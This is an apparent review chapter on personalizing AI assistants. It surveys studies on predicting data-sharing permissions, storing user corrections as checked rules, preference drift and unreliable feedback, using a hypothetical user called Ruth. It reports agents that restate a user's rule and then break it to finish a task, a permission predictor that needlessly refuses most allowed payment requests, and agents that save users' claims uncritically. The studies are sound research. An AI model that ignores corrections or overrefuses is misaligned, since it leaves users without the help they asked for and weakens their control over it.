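### Predicting what an agent may share

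Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, applied this approach to AI agents, which handle far more kinds of data than a phone's permission system. They recruited 205 people in the United States and asked them to imagine training a futuristic personal assistant. In one of the study's short invented scenarios, the user asks for last year's tax details, and a tax tool requests the user's social security number. For each item of data, participants could choose "always share", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" or "never share".

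Each participant answered 20 such questions. The 65 questions in the full pool covered 21 tools in eight domains, from entertainment to finance. In five of each person's 20 questions, the researchers added data that the task didn't need. Every question included a warning that the agent or its tools might collect too much data.

Wu and colleagues then built a two-part predictor. The first part is collaborative filtering, the technique behind many film and shopping recommendations. It gives every user and every request a list of numbers and repeatedly averages each list with those of its neighbours, so people who answered alike end up with similar lists. Multiplying a user's list by a request's list scores how likely the user is to say yes, much as PReF multiplies weights by functions.

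The second part is a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini. Its prompt contains the user's past decisions, age range, education and gender, and what the user has said about privacy and experience with AI. Unlike collaborative filtering, it can make predictions about kinds of data that no earlier user has decided on. The combined version adds only the collaborative filter's confident predictions, which cover 35% of requests, to the prompt as further examples. Accuracy fell when Wu and colleagues added all of the filter's predictions.

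The researchers tested the predictor on "always" and "never" answers only, and left out participants who had given such answers in fewer than five scenarios. This left 7,563 decisions by 181 people (5,244 permissions and 2,319 refusals). They divided each person's questions into five parts and predicted the answers in each part from the other four. They then repeated the test with smaller shares of each person's history.

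| Queries with past decisions | Accuracy | False grants, as a share of refusals | Needless refusals, as a share of permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.9% | 30.6% | 34.3% |
| 1–4 | 77.7% | 25.4% | 20.9% |
| 2–8 | 82.1% | 21.2% | 16.4% |
| 3–12 | 83.7% | 18.7% | 15.3% |
| 4–16 | 85.1% | 15.2% | 14.8% |

The accuracy figures for 2–8 and 3–12 queries follow from the two error rates and the numbers of permissions and refusals.

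With no history, the model was slightly less accurate than a predictor that allowed everything, which would have been right 69.3% of the time but would have made a false grant on every refusal. The first few decisions mainly reduced excess caution, with needless refusals falling by 13 percentage points and false grants by only five. After that, false grants fell faster, but even with the longest histories the model still allowed more than one in seven of the things users had refused.

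One query usually involves several items of data. The average participant contributed about 42 decisions, so a full history contained about 33 and a quarter of a history about eight. If an assistant had acted on these predictions from the start and heard about every error, it would have made roughly seven errors in the first 33 decisions, about two of them false grants and the rest needless refusals. With one-sided feedback, the user would have corrected only the two false grants, and the assistant would have learned more slowly than the table suggests.

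It is hard to tell how much of this came from other people's answers. With full histories, the language model alone was right 84.4% of the time, collaborative filtering alone 83.3%, and the combination 85.1%. The combination also made fewer false grants than the language model alone (15.2% compared with 17.9%). These gains are small, roughly the size of the variation between test runs, but Wu and colleagues made this comparison only with full histories, where other people's answers have the least to add. The language model has also learned from its training text what people generally consider private, so it uses some information about other people even without the collaborative filter.

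### Shared limits and personal ones

Many participants gave the same answer throughout a domain. About 85% either allowed everything or refused everything in entertainment and smart-home tasks, compared with 49% to 56% in work, health and social tasks, and 32% to 44% in shopping, finance and travel. An assistant may therefore be able to predict most users' other answers about entertainment from one answer about films, but it often can't predict their other answers about finance from one about a bank account.

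Participants also tended to answer alike. In 69.7% of cases where two people had answered the same requests, they gave similar answers on at least 60% of the data types. This is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems, because most answers were yes. Two people who each allow 80% of requests at random will agree on 68% of them on average.

The differences between types of data are more informative. Wu and colleagues report the standard deviation of participants' answers for each type, which can be converted into a split between yes and no.

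| Type of data | Standard deviation | Split between the two answers | Prediction accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbies and interests | 0.178 | 97 to 3 | 100% |
| Travel destination | 0.259 | 93 to 7 | 95.5% |
| Travel itinerary | 0.486 | 62 to 38 | 75.9% |
| Driver's license number | 0.489 | 60 to 40 | 71.4% |
| Employment details | 0.498 | 54 to 46 | 63.6% |

An assistant can fill in the first two rows from other people's answers and will seldom be wrong. Other people's answers about employment details don't help much in predicting Ruth's. The assistant also learns far more by asking her about those details than by asking about hobbies. Her answer to an evenly split question rules out about half of the population as a guide to her, while a yes about hobbies rules out 3%.

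On the most sensitive items, the predictor was too strict. Of the requests users would have allowed, it refused 87.5% of those for payment details and two-thirds of those for a driver's license number. An assistant this strict would keep failing at purchases and car hire, and its user would have to step in each time.

Consistent answers within a domain did not guarantee accurate predictions. Wu and colleagues link high accuracy to low variation, but smart-home requests had some of the most consistent answers and the lowest accuracy of any domain, 80.1%. A person who answers all such requests the same way is easy to predict only once the assistant knows what that person's usual answer is.

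### The users it predicted worst

The predictor's accuracy averaged 85.1% but varied widely between people. It made no errors for 12.7% of users and no false grants for 37.2%. Its accuracy averaged 69.7% for the worst-predicted fifth (36 people) and 97.6% for the best-predicted fifth. Some of this gap is luck, since ranking users by accuracy puts unlucky cases at the bottom. But if everyone had been equally predictable and had made 42 independent decisions, luck would have lowered the worst fifth's average only to around 77%.

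These users' self-reported trust in AI, use of AI and concern about privacy did not differ significantly from those of the best-predicted group, so a questionnaire at the start would not have identified them. Their histories were somewhat shorter, averaging decisions on 9.4 queries compared with 11.7, and their willingness to share tended to vary more between domains. The predictor was right only 49% of the time for one person who generally shared data for smart-home, travel and health tasks but refused it for social, financial and shopping ones. When one group of domains dominated this person's history, it misled the predictor about the other.

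Other people's answers sometimes misled the language model. Collaborative filtering's confident predictions were right 99.5% of the time for the users it predicted best but 89.5% for those it predicted worst, and the language model tended to follow these predictions even when they were wrong. A user with unusual limits therefore has to correct the assistant's assumptions about people in general as well as teach it her own limits. When Wu and colleagues let the predictor decide only the cases where it was most confident, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it left about three-quarters of the requests to the user.

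### Did participants mean what they answered?

The predictor was meant to match participants' choices, which were often poor by the study's own standard. Wu and colleagues had determined in advance which data each task needed. No participant shared exactly the necessary items throughout, and only 18.7% made the appropriate choice for at least 90% of the items. Sharing too much was the more common mistake, and only 3% of participants never did it. Participants shared the name of their workspace, a harmless but obscure item, in 88.9% of the cases where they should or could have withheld it.

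Before deciding on permissions, participants identified the data they thought a task required. They shared items they wrongly believed were necessary 78% of the time, and even items they correctly recognized as unnecessary more than a third of the time. A predictor that matched these answers perfectly would reproduce the oversharing.

Sharing too little is harder to interpret. Participants withheld passport information in 54% of requests and a child's name in 65%, and Wu and colleagues count this as a fault when the task needed the item. Ruth's rule, however, is meant to keep her passport number private even if she loses a booking. Wu and colleagues accept that many of these refusals were deliberate. Half of the people who withheld an account password, for example, had named finance as an area where they worried about privacy.

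Vignettes also have limits, because participants risked no real data and lost no bookings by refusing to share. The researchers asked about privacy at the start to make participants more careful, which may have made them stricter than they would be on a busy day. Participants were less willing to delegate when the assistant asked for information it didn't need, and the share who never chose "always share" rose from 17% to 26%. People may therefore withdraw permissions they gave in a vignette once a real assistant makes a mistake.

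The accuracy figures also leave out the hardest cases. On average, participants chose "always" for 33.8% of requests and "never" for 10.7%. For the remaining 55% or so, they made a decision for that occasion only and wanted the agent to ask again. The 85.1% figure therefore describes the decisions people were ready to make permanent, and is little evidence of how well anyone could predict the others.

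### Knowing the dimension but not the direction

In PReF's formula, the functions come from other people's answers, and the weights, including their signs, come from the new user's. If half of all users want more detail and half want less, the average weight is zero. The assistant can then learn from other people's answers that detail matters, but not whether Ruth is likely to want more or less of it.

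Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, found this pattern with an assistant that offers help unprompted. They trained it on the simulated reactions of 1,000 invented people, organized under five headings, including when to interrupt, how much to do without asking, and how to speak. They then showed 34 real participants pairs of responses to everyday situations, one personalized and one not. Participants preferred the personalized response in 62% of comparisons. Their explanations kept returning to the same few concerns, but they differed in what they wanted. Xuan and colleagues concluded that data from a population can identify the dimensions of people's preferences but can't fully determine which way each user leans on them.

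The evidence is stronger for the second half of that conclusion than for the first. The researchers took their five headings from earlier studies, so the participants' comments confirm that the headings are useful but don't show that the simulated population revealed them. Results improved when the training population grew from 10 to 100 simulated people, then levelled off or fell slightly between 100 and 1,000, possibly because the additional people repeated preferences already there.

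An artificial population may also share the habits of the model that generated it. GPT-4.1 produced the assistant's training data. When GPT-4.1 also played the users in the test, the assistant correctly judged whether to speak or stay silent at 87.5% of the possible moments. The figure fell to 54.6% when Claude Sonnet 4 played the users and to 40.4% when Llama 3.1 did. If one simulated population's answers transfer so poorly to another, an assistant should quickly stop relying on them when a real user contradicts them.

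Sometimes the user's request shows which style of answer they want. In *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) took two dimensions from recurring preferences in a survey, warm or impersonal and concise or thorough, and trained a separate add-on to a language model for each of the four styles. A small classifier reads each request and selects the styles, so the same person can get a short answer to one question and a long one to the next. This works when people put their wishes into the request, as in "keep it friendly and short", but a request to book a hotel doesn't show whether Ruth's passport number may go on the form.

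## Remembering a correction, following it and replacing it

When Ruth's assistant put her passport number in a car-hire form, she told it, "Don't give that out." In the theory of mistake bounds, such a correction takes effect at once, because the learner deletes every rule that would have allowed the disclosure. But a real assistant must recognize the message as a lasting instruction, decide what it covers, store it, find it again when a visa form arrives months later, act on it, and revise it if Ruth changes her mind. If each step worked nine times in ten, independently of the rest, all six would work only 53% of the time.

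### Noticing a correction and giving it a scope

Ruth's message doesn't mention the passport number by name or say who may not have it. TellOnce, Zhou and colleagues' system for coding agents, handles such messages in three steps. First, a language model reads only the message and decides whether it might contain something worth learning, leaning towards yes when it is unsure. The second step reads the recent conversation to find out what words like "that" refer to. The third step writes the rule, including its scope, and must support it with the user's own words. If the scope is still unclear, the system doesn't activate any rule.

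The system also has to distinguish lasting instructions from temporary ones. If a user who likes short answers writes "be detailed this time", the system keeps the stored preference, but if the user writes "from now on, be more detailed", the system replaces it.

Zhou and colleagues tested these steps on 192 instructions, which expressed each of 24 habits in eight ways. The system rejected all 48 instructions that applied to a single task, and held back on all 24 that left it unclear when the rule should apply. Of the 120 clear, lasting instructions, it missed seven and distorted eight when storing them, so one in eight went wrong before the agent had started its next task.

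Storing no rule when a correction is unclear is sensible for matters of style, where a wrong rule would spoil many later tasks. It is riskier for Ruth, because if the assistant can't tell whether "don't give that out" covers airlines and so stores nothing, it may put her number on the next form. Asking her one question would settle whether airlines are covered.

### Finding the correction again

Many memory systems search for notes by similarity. They turn each note and each new request into a list of numbers, then return the notes whose numbers are closest to the request's. This often works for facts but works much less well for corrections.

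*Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with four simulated users, each with preferences about 14 aspects of an assistant's behaviour, such as how much it does unasked and whether it sends reminders. The preferences could differ between work and private life. After 99 sessions over four simulated months, the agents had to choose the right behaviour in new tasks. Random guessing would be right 45.2% of the time, and agents with no memory were right 49.6% of the time. Three memory systems that searched by similarity scored between 49.9% and 50.0%. Only a plain text file that the agent read in full before every task clearly raised the score, to 59.2%.

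The searches were retrieving the wrong material. When Li and colleagues inspected what the agents saw before choosing, an applicable preference appeared in only 7 of 334 cases with similarity search, compared with 60 of 111 with the text file. In one case, a user had objected to an unprompted reminder, and every memory system had stored the objection. One search returned the old reminder but not the objection, the other two returned unrelated events, and all three agents chose to keep reaching out unprompted. Ruth's visa form could cause the same failure because it resembles her earlier travel paperwork more than a complaint about car hire.

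An assistant can avoid searching for its most general rules by always including them in the model's instructions. The system in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) does this with up to ten preferences that apply everywhere, and searches only for those tied to a context. This would suit Ruth's bans, which are few and serious, but not everything she has ever said. When Hao and colleagues gave a small model every preference it had extracted from simulated users, who had 43 each on average, it completed 50.9% of its tasks, compared with 54.3% with no memory.

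### In view and still broken

An agent may not follow a rule even when it has the rule in front of it. Zhou and colleagues call the difference between having a correction available and acting on it the access-compliance gap, and they measured it using one person's real corrections. They collected 32 long transcripts of that person's work with coding agents over about two months and found 142 cases where they could match a correction with behaviour that violated it. From these they made 19 test tasks with 29 checks, such as whether the agent had removed its temporary files before finishing. They used the other 123 cases to build the agents' memories.

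Six models then attempted the tasks under five conditions.

| What the agent had besides the task | Checks satisfied |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.6% |
| Up to five notes retrieved by Mem0, a widely used memory system | 42.5% |
| The rules relevant to the task, as text | 54.0% |
| All 29 rules, as text | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules with a stated scope, checked during the work | 70.1% |

An agent using Mem0 may fail because it didn't receive the right note or because it ignored the note, and the Mem0 result doesn't separate the two. When agents could see all the rules, only the second fault was possible, and they still failed 45% of the checks. Some repeated the rule in their plan but didn't follow it. Others recognized the rule but treated it as less important than finishing the task.

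Selecting the relevant rules didn't help. The difference between 54.0% and 55.0% is less than two of the 174 judgments produced by six models and 29 checks. The 16-point gain in the last row is much larger, but that condition changed both the form of the rules and the checking, so the diagnostic can't show how much each contributed. The test also covered only one user's habits and 19 tasks, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often agents in general disobey. They do show that an assistant can fail to follow a correction even when it is in its context.

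### From a correction to a check

TellOnce's remedy is to prepare a test for each rule in advance. Ordinary code can test a simple rule that applies everywhere, such as a word limit. For a rule that needs interpretation, the system writes a description of when it applies, what counts as breaking it and what evidence is needed, and a language model judges the agent's work against that description. If a rule is clear but the system can't produce a reliable test, the system gives it to the agent only as text, without a test.

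Before using a check, the system writes three to nine example cases, including some that follow the rule, some that break it and some to which it doesn't apply. A separate model call labels these cases without access to the intended answers. The system uses the check only if these labels match the intended answers and the check gets every case right.

The system can run checks at three points during a task. Before an action, it can block the action. After an action, it can only tell the agent what went wrong. Before the agent delivers its final answer, the system can send the work back for revision, up to three times per request. Any of these checks would be enough for a badly formatted report, but only the first can stop the agent from disclosing Ruth's passport number.

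A check can also return "unknown" when it lacks evidence, in which case TellOnce gives a reminder but blocks nothing. That makes sense for a coding agent, which would otherwise keep stopping. For irreversible actions, Ruth would be safer if "unknown" made the assistant ask her first. A check that searched each form for the digits of her passport number would leave less room for doubt, but it would stop working once she renewed her passport.

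Few rules reach this stage. In a test with 31 rules, the system correctly declined to write checks for 19 because the evidence available during a task wasn't enough to tell whether the agent had complied. Of the other 12, eight got a check that passed all its test cases. In a separate test, the language model that applies the interpretive checks was right in 45 of 48 cases.

A system can also miss more of the relevant rules as its collection grows. TellOnce selected 93.3% of the rules that applied to a new task when it had 47 stored, but only 80.0% when it had 497. An agent can't follow or check a rule that the system didn't select, so the assistant may overlook a larger share of a user's corrections once there are hundreds of them.

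### New tasks without further corrections

The main experiment tested the whole process. Three simulated users, each with a hidden profile of preferences, corrected agents during a learning period. The researchers then froze the agents' memories and gave the agents new tasks with no further corrections. The tasks came from ClawArena, which consists of long projects in a changing set of files, and from the travel-planning part of MemoryArena. A simulated user could object once per question during the learning period, which allowed up to 240 corrections on ClawArena and 211 on the travel tasks.

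The table shows the share of test questions on which the agent broke at least one preference. PGMem, which stores what it learns about a user as a graph, was the strongest competitor.

| Benchmark | Model | No memory | Mem0 | PGMem | TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena | GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 83.1% | 73.6% | 34.7% |
| ClawArena | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 93.0% | 81.5% | 39.2% |
| ClawArena | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 96.1% | 88.1% | 68.8% |
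| Travel planning | GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5% | 53.6% | 36.5% | 13.6% |
| Travel planning | GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% | 47.5% | 15.6% | 12.6% |
| Travel planning | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8% | 33.8% | 32.7% | 14.5% |

TellOnce had the fewest violations in every row, and its agents did their tasks about as well as the others. The remaining violation rates look high partly because a single lapse counts against a question. If five preferences applied to each question and the agent followed each one 92% of the time, it would still break at least one on 34% of questions.

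Much of the improvement came from writing the corrections down well. On ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna's violation rate fell from 99.8% to 54.6% when it received all of TellOnce's rules as text. Selecting the relevant rules lowered the rate to 49.8%, and checking and revision lowered it to 34.7%. On the travel tasks, the relevant rules as text lowered the rate to 14.3%, and the checks lowered it by less than one percentage point further. An assistant that can't run checks would therefore still benefit from storing each correction as a clear rule with a scope.

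The simulated users are the weakest part of the evidence. Zhou and colleagues compared their simulation procedure with the real behaviour of five AI researchers at 790 moments. It was good at predicting when a person would object, detecting 95% of the real corrections and staying silent at 94% of the moments when the person had said nothing. But its objection matched the person's actual complaint in only 67% of cases. Real users may therefore teach an agent different things, and some of their complaints may be harder to interpret.

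People seem to notice the benefit of memory. In a study with human participants, *MultiSessionCollab* (2026) compared agents with and without memory over several sessions. The agents with memory needed progressively fewer turns than the others to satisfy people, and their lead in overall satisfaction grew. The study measured preferences about how an agent collaborates, so it doesn't show how often an agent with memory would break a ban.

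### An exception, then a change of mind

So far, the rule itself has stayed the same. Personalized Agents from Human Feedback (PAHF), a method Liang and colleagues developed largely at Meta, combines questions and corrections for users whose preferences have exceptions and change over time. Their example follows a user called Kate over three days.

| Day | Relevant notes | The agent | Kate | Notes afterwards |
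|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | asks which drink she prefers | "Coke" | Coke |
| 2, Kate is sleepy | Coke | serves Coke | prefers tea when sleepy | Coke; tea when sleepy |
| 3 | Coke; tea when sleepy | serves tea | now prefers coffee | Coke; coffee when sleepy (or coffee always) |

The agent's question on the first day prevented an error. On the second day, the agent had no reason to ask, because its note seemed to answer the question. The note was correct but too broad, and only a correction could reveal the exception. By the third day, the note was out of date.

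The third correction is also harder to store than the second. Kate may want coffee only when she is sleepy, or she may have given up Coke as well. If the agent chooses the wrong reading, it will make a second error over the same change of mind. When PAHF updates an existing note, a language model merges the old and new information, and a faulty merge could delete the default along with the exception.

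Ruth's ban could go through the same stages. After saying "Don't give that out" about her passport number, she might let the assistant give it to airlines, then withdraw that permission after a data breach. An assistant that took her permission for airlines as an end to the whole ban would start giving the number to hotels again.

Earlier research on learning from edits had shown that an over-general note can be worse than no note. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, had a simulated user revise an agent's drafts over 200 rounds. The user wanted different styles for different kinds of document, such as bullet points for encyclopedia articles and a playful story for news. When an agent kept condensing all the edits into one general preference, its summaries needed 20% more editing than those of an agent that learned nothing.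 When the agent instead inferred a preference for each document and reused those from similar documents, editing fell by about 31% for summaries and 73% for e-mails.

Newer systems still have this problem. The text file that did best in Li and colleagues' study of interaction preferences did not help agents separate work from private life. When a user wanted different behaviour in the two settings, agents with the file chose correctly in both only 14.4% of the time, compared with 21.8% for agents with no memory. In 26.9% of these cases, they applied the preference from one setting to the other. For example, one user asked for one task at a time in a private conversation, and the file recorded this as a general rule. Learning each context separately avoids this mistake, but the errors from each context then add up, as the mistake bounds for separate caps showed.

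### Why a confident assistant stops asking

PAHF's agent asks the user only when a request seems unclear. Once it has a note that seems to fit, the request no longer seems unclear, so the agent acts without asking. If the user's preference has changed since the note was saved, the agent keeps making the same error.

An assistant that keeps a list of possible rules has the same weakness. Suppose it has narrowed Ruth's cap to exactly $80, and she then lowers it to $50. The assistant already deleted the $50 cap from its list when she approved the $75 coat. Every remaining rule allows a $70 purchase, so an assistant that asks only when the rules give different answers will buy without asking.

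Liang and colleagues prove that corrections are necessary when a user's preference changes without warning. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks, the preference switches once at a random moment, and nothing in the tasks reveals when. An agent that neither asks the user nor is told about its errors can't detect the switch. By task *t*, the switch has happened with probability *t*/1,000, so the agent does best by following the old preference for the first 500 tasks and the new one after that. It still makes 250 errors on average, a quarter of all tasks, and this share stays the same however many tasks there are. An agent that learns the right action from its first error after each switch makes at most one error per switch.

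The proof assumes that the agent asks no questions because nothing seems unclear. An assistant that allowed for its notes going out of date might check them occasionally. If it asked about the preference every 45 tasks, it would ask about 22 questions in 1,000 tasks and act on the wrong preference for about 22 tasks after the switch. That is far better than 250 errors, although if the user notices the first error, a single correction can update the preference without the questions or the later errors.

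A second proposition covers requests that really are unclear. An agent that never asks gets a fixed share of them wrong. If an agent asks questions with *m* possible answers, and each answer cuts the probability of a wrong action to at most 1/*m* of its previous value, that probability is at most *m*^(−*k*) after *k* questions. With three possible answers per question, the chance of error is at most 1 in 9 after two questions and 1 in 27 after three.

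The condition on the questions is a strong one. Suppose Kate's favourite is equally likely to be any of nine drinks, so a guess is wrong 89% of the time. If she says which group of three contains her favourite, the agent must still choose among three drinks, and its guess is wrong 67% of the time. The proposition assumes that one such question would bring this figure below 30%. A second question identifies the drink exactly. The formula therefore underestimates the error rate after one question and overestimates it after two.

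Combining the two propositions gives PAHF's main theorem. If preferences change *K* times over *T* tasks, and a share γ of the tasks is unclear, the expected number of errors is at most of the order of

*K* + γ*T* *m*^(−*k*)

With 1,000 tasks, four changes, 200 unclear requests and two three-way questions per unclear request, the sum is 4 + 200/9, or about 26 errors. Asking seven questions per unclear request would reduce the sum to about four errors, but the user would have to answer 1,400 questions instead of 400.

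### One error per change in theory, three failures in ten in practice

Liang and colleagues tested PAHF with simulated users in four phases. In the first phase, agents started with empty memories and learned from questions, corrections or both, repeating the same tasks several times. In the second, they faced new tasks without feedback. In the third, the users' preferences changed and the agents learned again. The fourth was another test without feedback. In one set of tasks, a simulated household or office robot fetched and put away objects for 40 users. In the other, an agent chose products for 20 shoppers, or bought nothing if no product was acceptable.

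These are the success rates in the two test phases, with GPT-4o as the agent.

| Feedback during learning | Robot, original preferences | Robot, changed preferences | Shopping, original preferences | Shopping, changed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
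| Both (PAHF) | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

The robot tasks confirm that confident notes can be harmful. After the preferences changed, the agent that could only ask questions did worse than the agent with no memory, because it kept following its old notes. The agent that received only corrections did nearly as well in the tests as the agent that received both kinds of feedback, but it made more errors early in learning. The shopping results are harder to interpret because all three agents with memory did much better after the change than before it. The second period of learning must have helped them in some way that had little to do with correcting old notes.

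The best agents still failed about three times in ten after a whole period of relearning, partly because the experiment changed many preferences at once. The researchers reshuffled each shopper's preferences on three features of each of ten kinds of product, which makes 30 features to relearn. In the robot tasks, they reversed the user's preferences in nine categories, many of which had several exceptions by context. Even if an agent learned each change after a single error, 30 changes would take up two-thirds of the 45 shopping tasks in one pass.

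The corrections were also less informative than the theorem requires. The theorem assumes that each correction reveals enough for the agent to act correctly until the next change, but the simulated shopper only pointed out the feature that made the chosen product unacceptable, which doesn't identify the values the shopper would accept. The agent could ask only one question per task, so it could settle at most one of a product's three features before choosing.

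The theorem also assumes that the agent finds the right note and applies it correctly. A product is acceptable only if all three of its features are, so an agent that judged each feature correctly 89% of the time would judge all three correctly only about 70% of the time. A better model can prevent some of these errors. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, PAHF's success rate on the robot tasks rose to 82.3% before the change and 78.8% after it. GPT-4.1 brought no improvement in shopping, where the rates were 38.3% and 67.4%. Both models are now old, so newer ones may do better, but the information missing from the corrections would limit them too.

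For Ruth, the theorem is best read as a minimum. When she changes her mind, she will usually have to correct the assistant at least once, and she will have to correct it more if her new rule has several parts or if her objection mentions only one of them.

### Knowing when a rule has expired

Few studies estimate how often people's preferences change. For *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. Participants named a new experience they had planned and rated six preferences that it might affect, then rated the same six again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the 470 events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of this movement may be ordinary inconsistency in survey answers. The ratings also covered matters such as food, daily routine and attitudes to risk, and a ban like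 Ruth's may be more stable. *PersonaMem-v3* found more persistence in records of what real users engaged with online. Of the 1,554 interests it followed, 77% were reinforced by repeated engagement and 13% faded.

People often mention the event that changed their preference without saying that the preference changed. *HorizonBench* includes a user who likes philosophical discussion in the form of questions, becomes a chief executive, and from then on prefers direct advice. The benchmark asks models which of five responses suits such a user now, and one of the five fits the old preference. The questions are hard because Li and colleagues kept only those that all five models on a panel got wrong without the conversation history. Several of those models also took the test. The best of 25 models was right 52.8% of the time, and all 25 chose the outdated preference more often than if their errors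 had been spread evenly across the wrong answers.

GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon scored 27% and 58% when they saw only the relevant conversations. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised these scores by 22 and 11 points. If Ruth's circumstances change, she should therefore tell her assistant what that means for its instructions rather than leave it to work this out. The assistant would also be unwise to drop a ban merely because it heard about an event. If it learns that Ruth is having dinner with her former business partner, it should ask her whether the ban still holds before writing to him.

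An assistant's memory can keep an old preference alongside the new one even after the user has stated the change. In an example from *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), a memory that kept a running summary crossed out a user's former liking for spicy food and pork. A memory based on similarity search kept returning the past text that most resembled the request, without marking what was outdated. *PersonaMem-v3* reports that Mem0, when used with similarity search, relied on an outdated preference in 51.4% of the paper's tests of short-lived preferences.

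It therefore matters whether the assistant changes the note itself. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) examines agents that accept a user's claim too readily and save it. When the user took the claim back in conversation, one agent's failure rate on later questions in the same field fell only from 36.3% to 33.6%. Two turns of explicitly editing the stored notes reduced its failure rate on all later questions from 35.3% to 29.9%, although about three-quarters of the saved claims were still somewhere in the notes. Ruth may therefore want to ask to see the revised rule, since an acknowledgement doesn't prove that the assistant changed anything.

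Corrections also work much better for new restrictions than for lifted ones. If Ruth lowers her cap to $50, she will object to the assistant's next $70 purchase. If she raises it to $120, the assistant will keep declining $100 items, and as in the apple-tasting model, she may never find out. If she reconciles with her brother-in-law, the assistant could leave his messages unanswered for years. PAHF's theorem gives one error per change, but that number becomes unlimited when nobody sees the errors.

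The assistant can guard against this by recording the date of each ban and asking about the oldest ones. It could ask Ruth, "In March you told me not to write to your brother-in-law. Is that still right?" She would need only a few seconds to answer. If she had twelve bans and the assistant asked about one a month, it would check each ban once a year.

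## Silence, politeness and users who are unsure

A yearly check on a ban helps only if Ruth answers correctly. Under the halving algorithm, one wrong verdict permanently deletes the true rule. Missing feedback does less damage. Suppose Ruth notices only half of the assistant's errors, and the assistant draws no conclusions from her silence. Her original limits could then cause about 38 errors on average instead of 19, but she would still send at most 19 corrections.

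### How many answers outweigh a wrong one?

Suppose each of Ruth's answers has a 20% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The assistant can ask the same question several times and follow the majority. With three answers, the majority is wrong if at least two answers are wrong, which has a probability of 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or 10.4%.

| Answers | Chance that the majority is wrong |
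|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% |
| 3 | 10.4% |
| 5 | 5.8% |
| 7 | 3.3% |
| 9 | 2.0% |

Getting below 5% takes seven answers. The assistant can stop as soon as four of them agree, so it would ask 4.9 times on average.

The assistant needs more extra answers to offset errors when one conclusion depends on many answers. Finding a cap among 1,024 values takes ten reliable answers. If each answer is wrong a fifth of the time, the same search needs a majority vote of 15 answers at each price, or 150 in all, to keep the overall risk of error below 5%. A more efficient search can need fewer, but still more than 30, because each answer carries only 28% as much information as a reliable one.

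An error rate of 20% is plausible. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. We would expect this level of agreement if each choice had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, because two choices match when both are right or both are wrong (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Agreement was 74% when the first preference had been strong and 59% when it had been slight.

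Researchers rarely check whether the same person gives the same answer twice. According to *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-processing research report measuring this.

### Asking the same person again

Ruth's errors are unlikely to be independent. She may remember her last answer and repeat it, or misread the question the same way each time. Suppose she misunderstands one question in ten and always answers it wrongly, and answers the others wrongly at random 11% of the time. A single answer is wrong 20% of the time. A majority of seven is wrong 10.4% of the time, compared with 3.3% if her errors were independent, and even a thousand answers would not bring the figure below 10%.

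Researchers have to disguise repeated questions to get fresh answers from the same people. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people over three to five sessions which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Six of the choices came back twice in every session, and the researchers shuffled the patients and their features so that participants wouldn't recognize the repeats. Participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the choice.

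People were less consistent when the choice was hard for them, when they weighed more features and, to a lesser extent, when they took longer to decide. Ruth's answers will therefore be least reliable on the borderline cases that the assistant most needs to ask about. Keswani and colleagues also trained a separate model on each person's choices. One type of model was wrong 16 percentage points more often for the participants whose answers and apparent reasoning both shifted most than for the steadiest group.

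Asking users for a reason can help, but it can also change their answer. In the interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), some participants changed their minds about whether a feature mattered while explaining their view.

The assistant will usually learn more by asking about a new case under the same rule than by repeating the old question. If Ruth says her cap is $80, it could ask about a $90 lamp next week and an $85 coat next month, since she can't answer those questions from memory.

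### Silence that is not consent

The assistant can infer more from Ruth's silence if she checks its work often. Suppose one action in ten crosses a limit, and she never comments on the others. If she catches half of the violations, her silence lowers the chance that an action was forbidden from 10% to 5.3%, but if she catches only one in ten, it lowers the chance to just 9.1%. An assistant that recorded each silence as permission would soon have a long list of forbidden actions marked as allowed.

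People stay silent more often than simulated users do. In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025), language models playing the user gave positive feedback in almost every conversation and often promised to follow the advice, while human users more often gave no explicit feedback. The real conversations in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* contain little praise but many complaints, especially in later turns.

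If the assistant asks Ruth whether it may send her passport number and she doesn't reply, it doesn't have permission, however long it waits.

### Thanks for a failed attempt

Praise can mislead an assistant more than silence can, because it looks like a judgment of the assistant's work. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a theory from 1994 that people apply social rules to computers even when they know no person is there. Ruth might therefore write "Thanks for trying, I'll do it myself" after a failure, as she would to a human assistant.

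In *Learning through Discernment*, Sirisilp Kongsilp tested how such courtesy affects a model that learns from it. The models were small, with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, and all the users were simulated. In most of the 127 runs, the smaller model attempted 30 tasks a day in WebShop, a simulated online store. A judge then decided which attempts were good enough to learn from, and the model trained on those overnight. Each morning it was tested on 50 other shopping tasks and scored from 0 to 100. The runs lasted from six days to a year.

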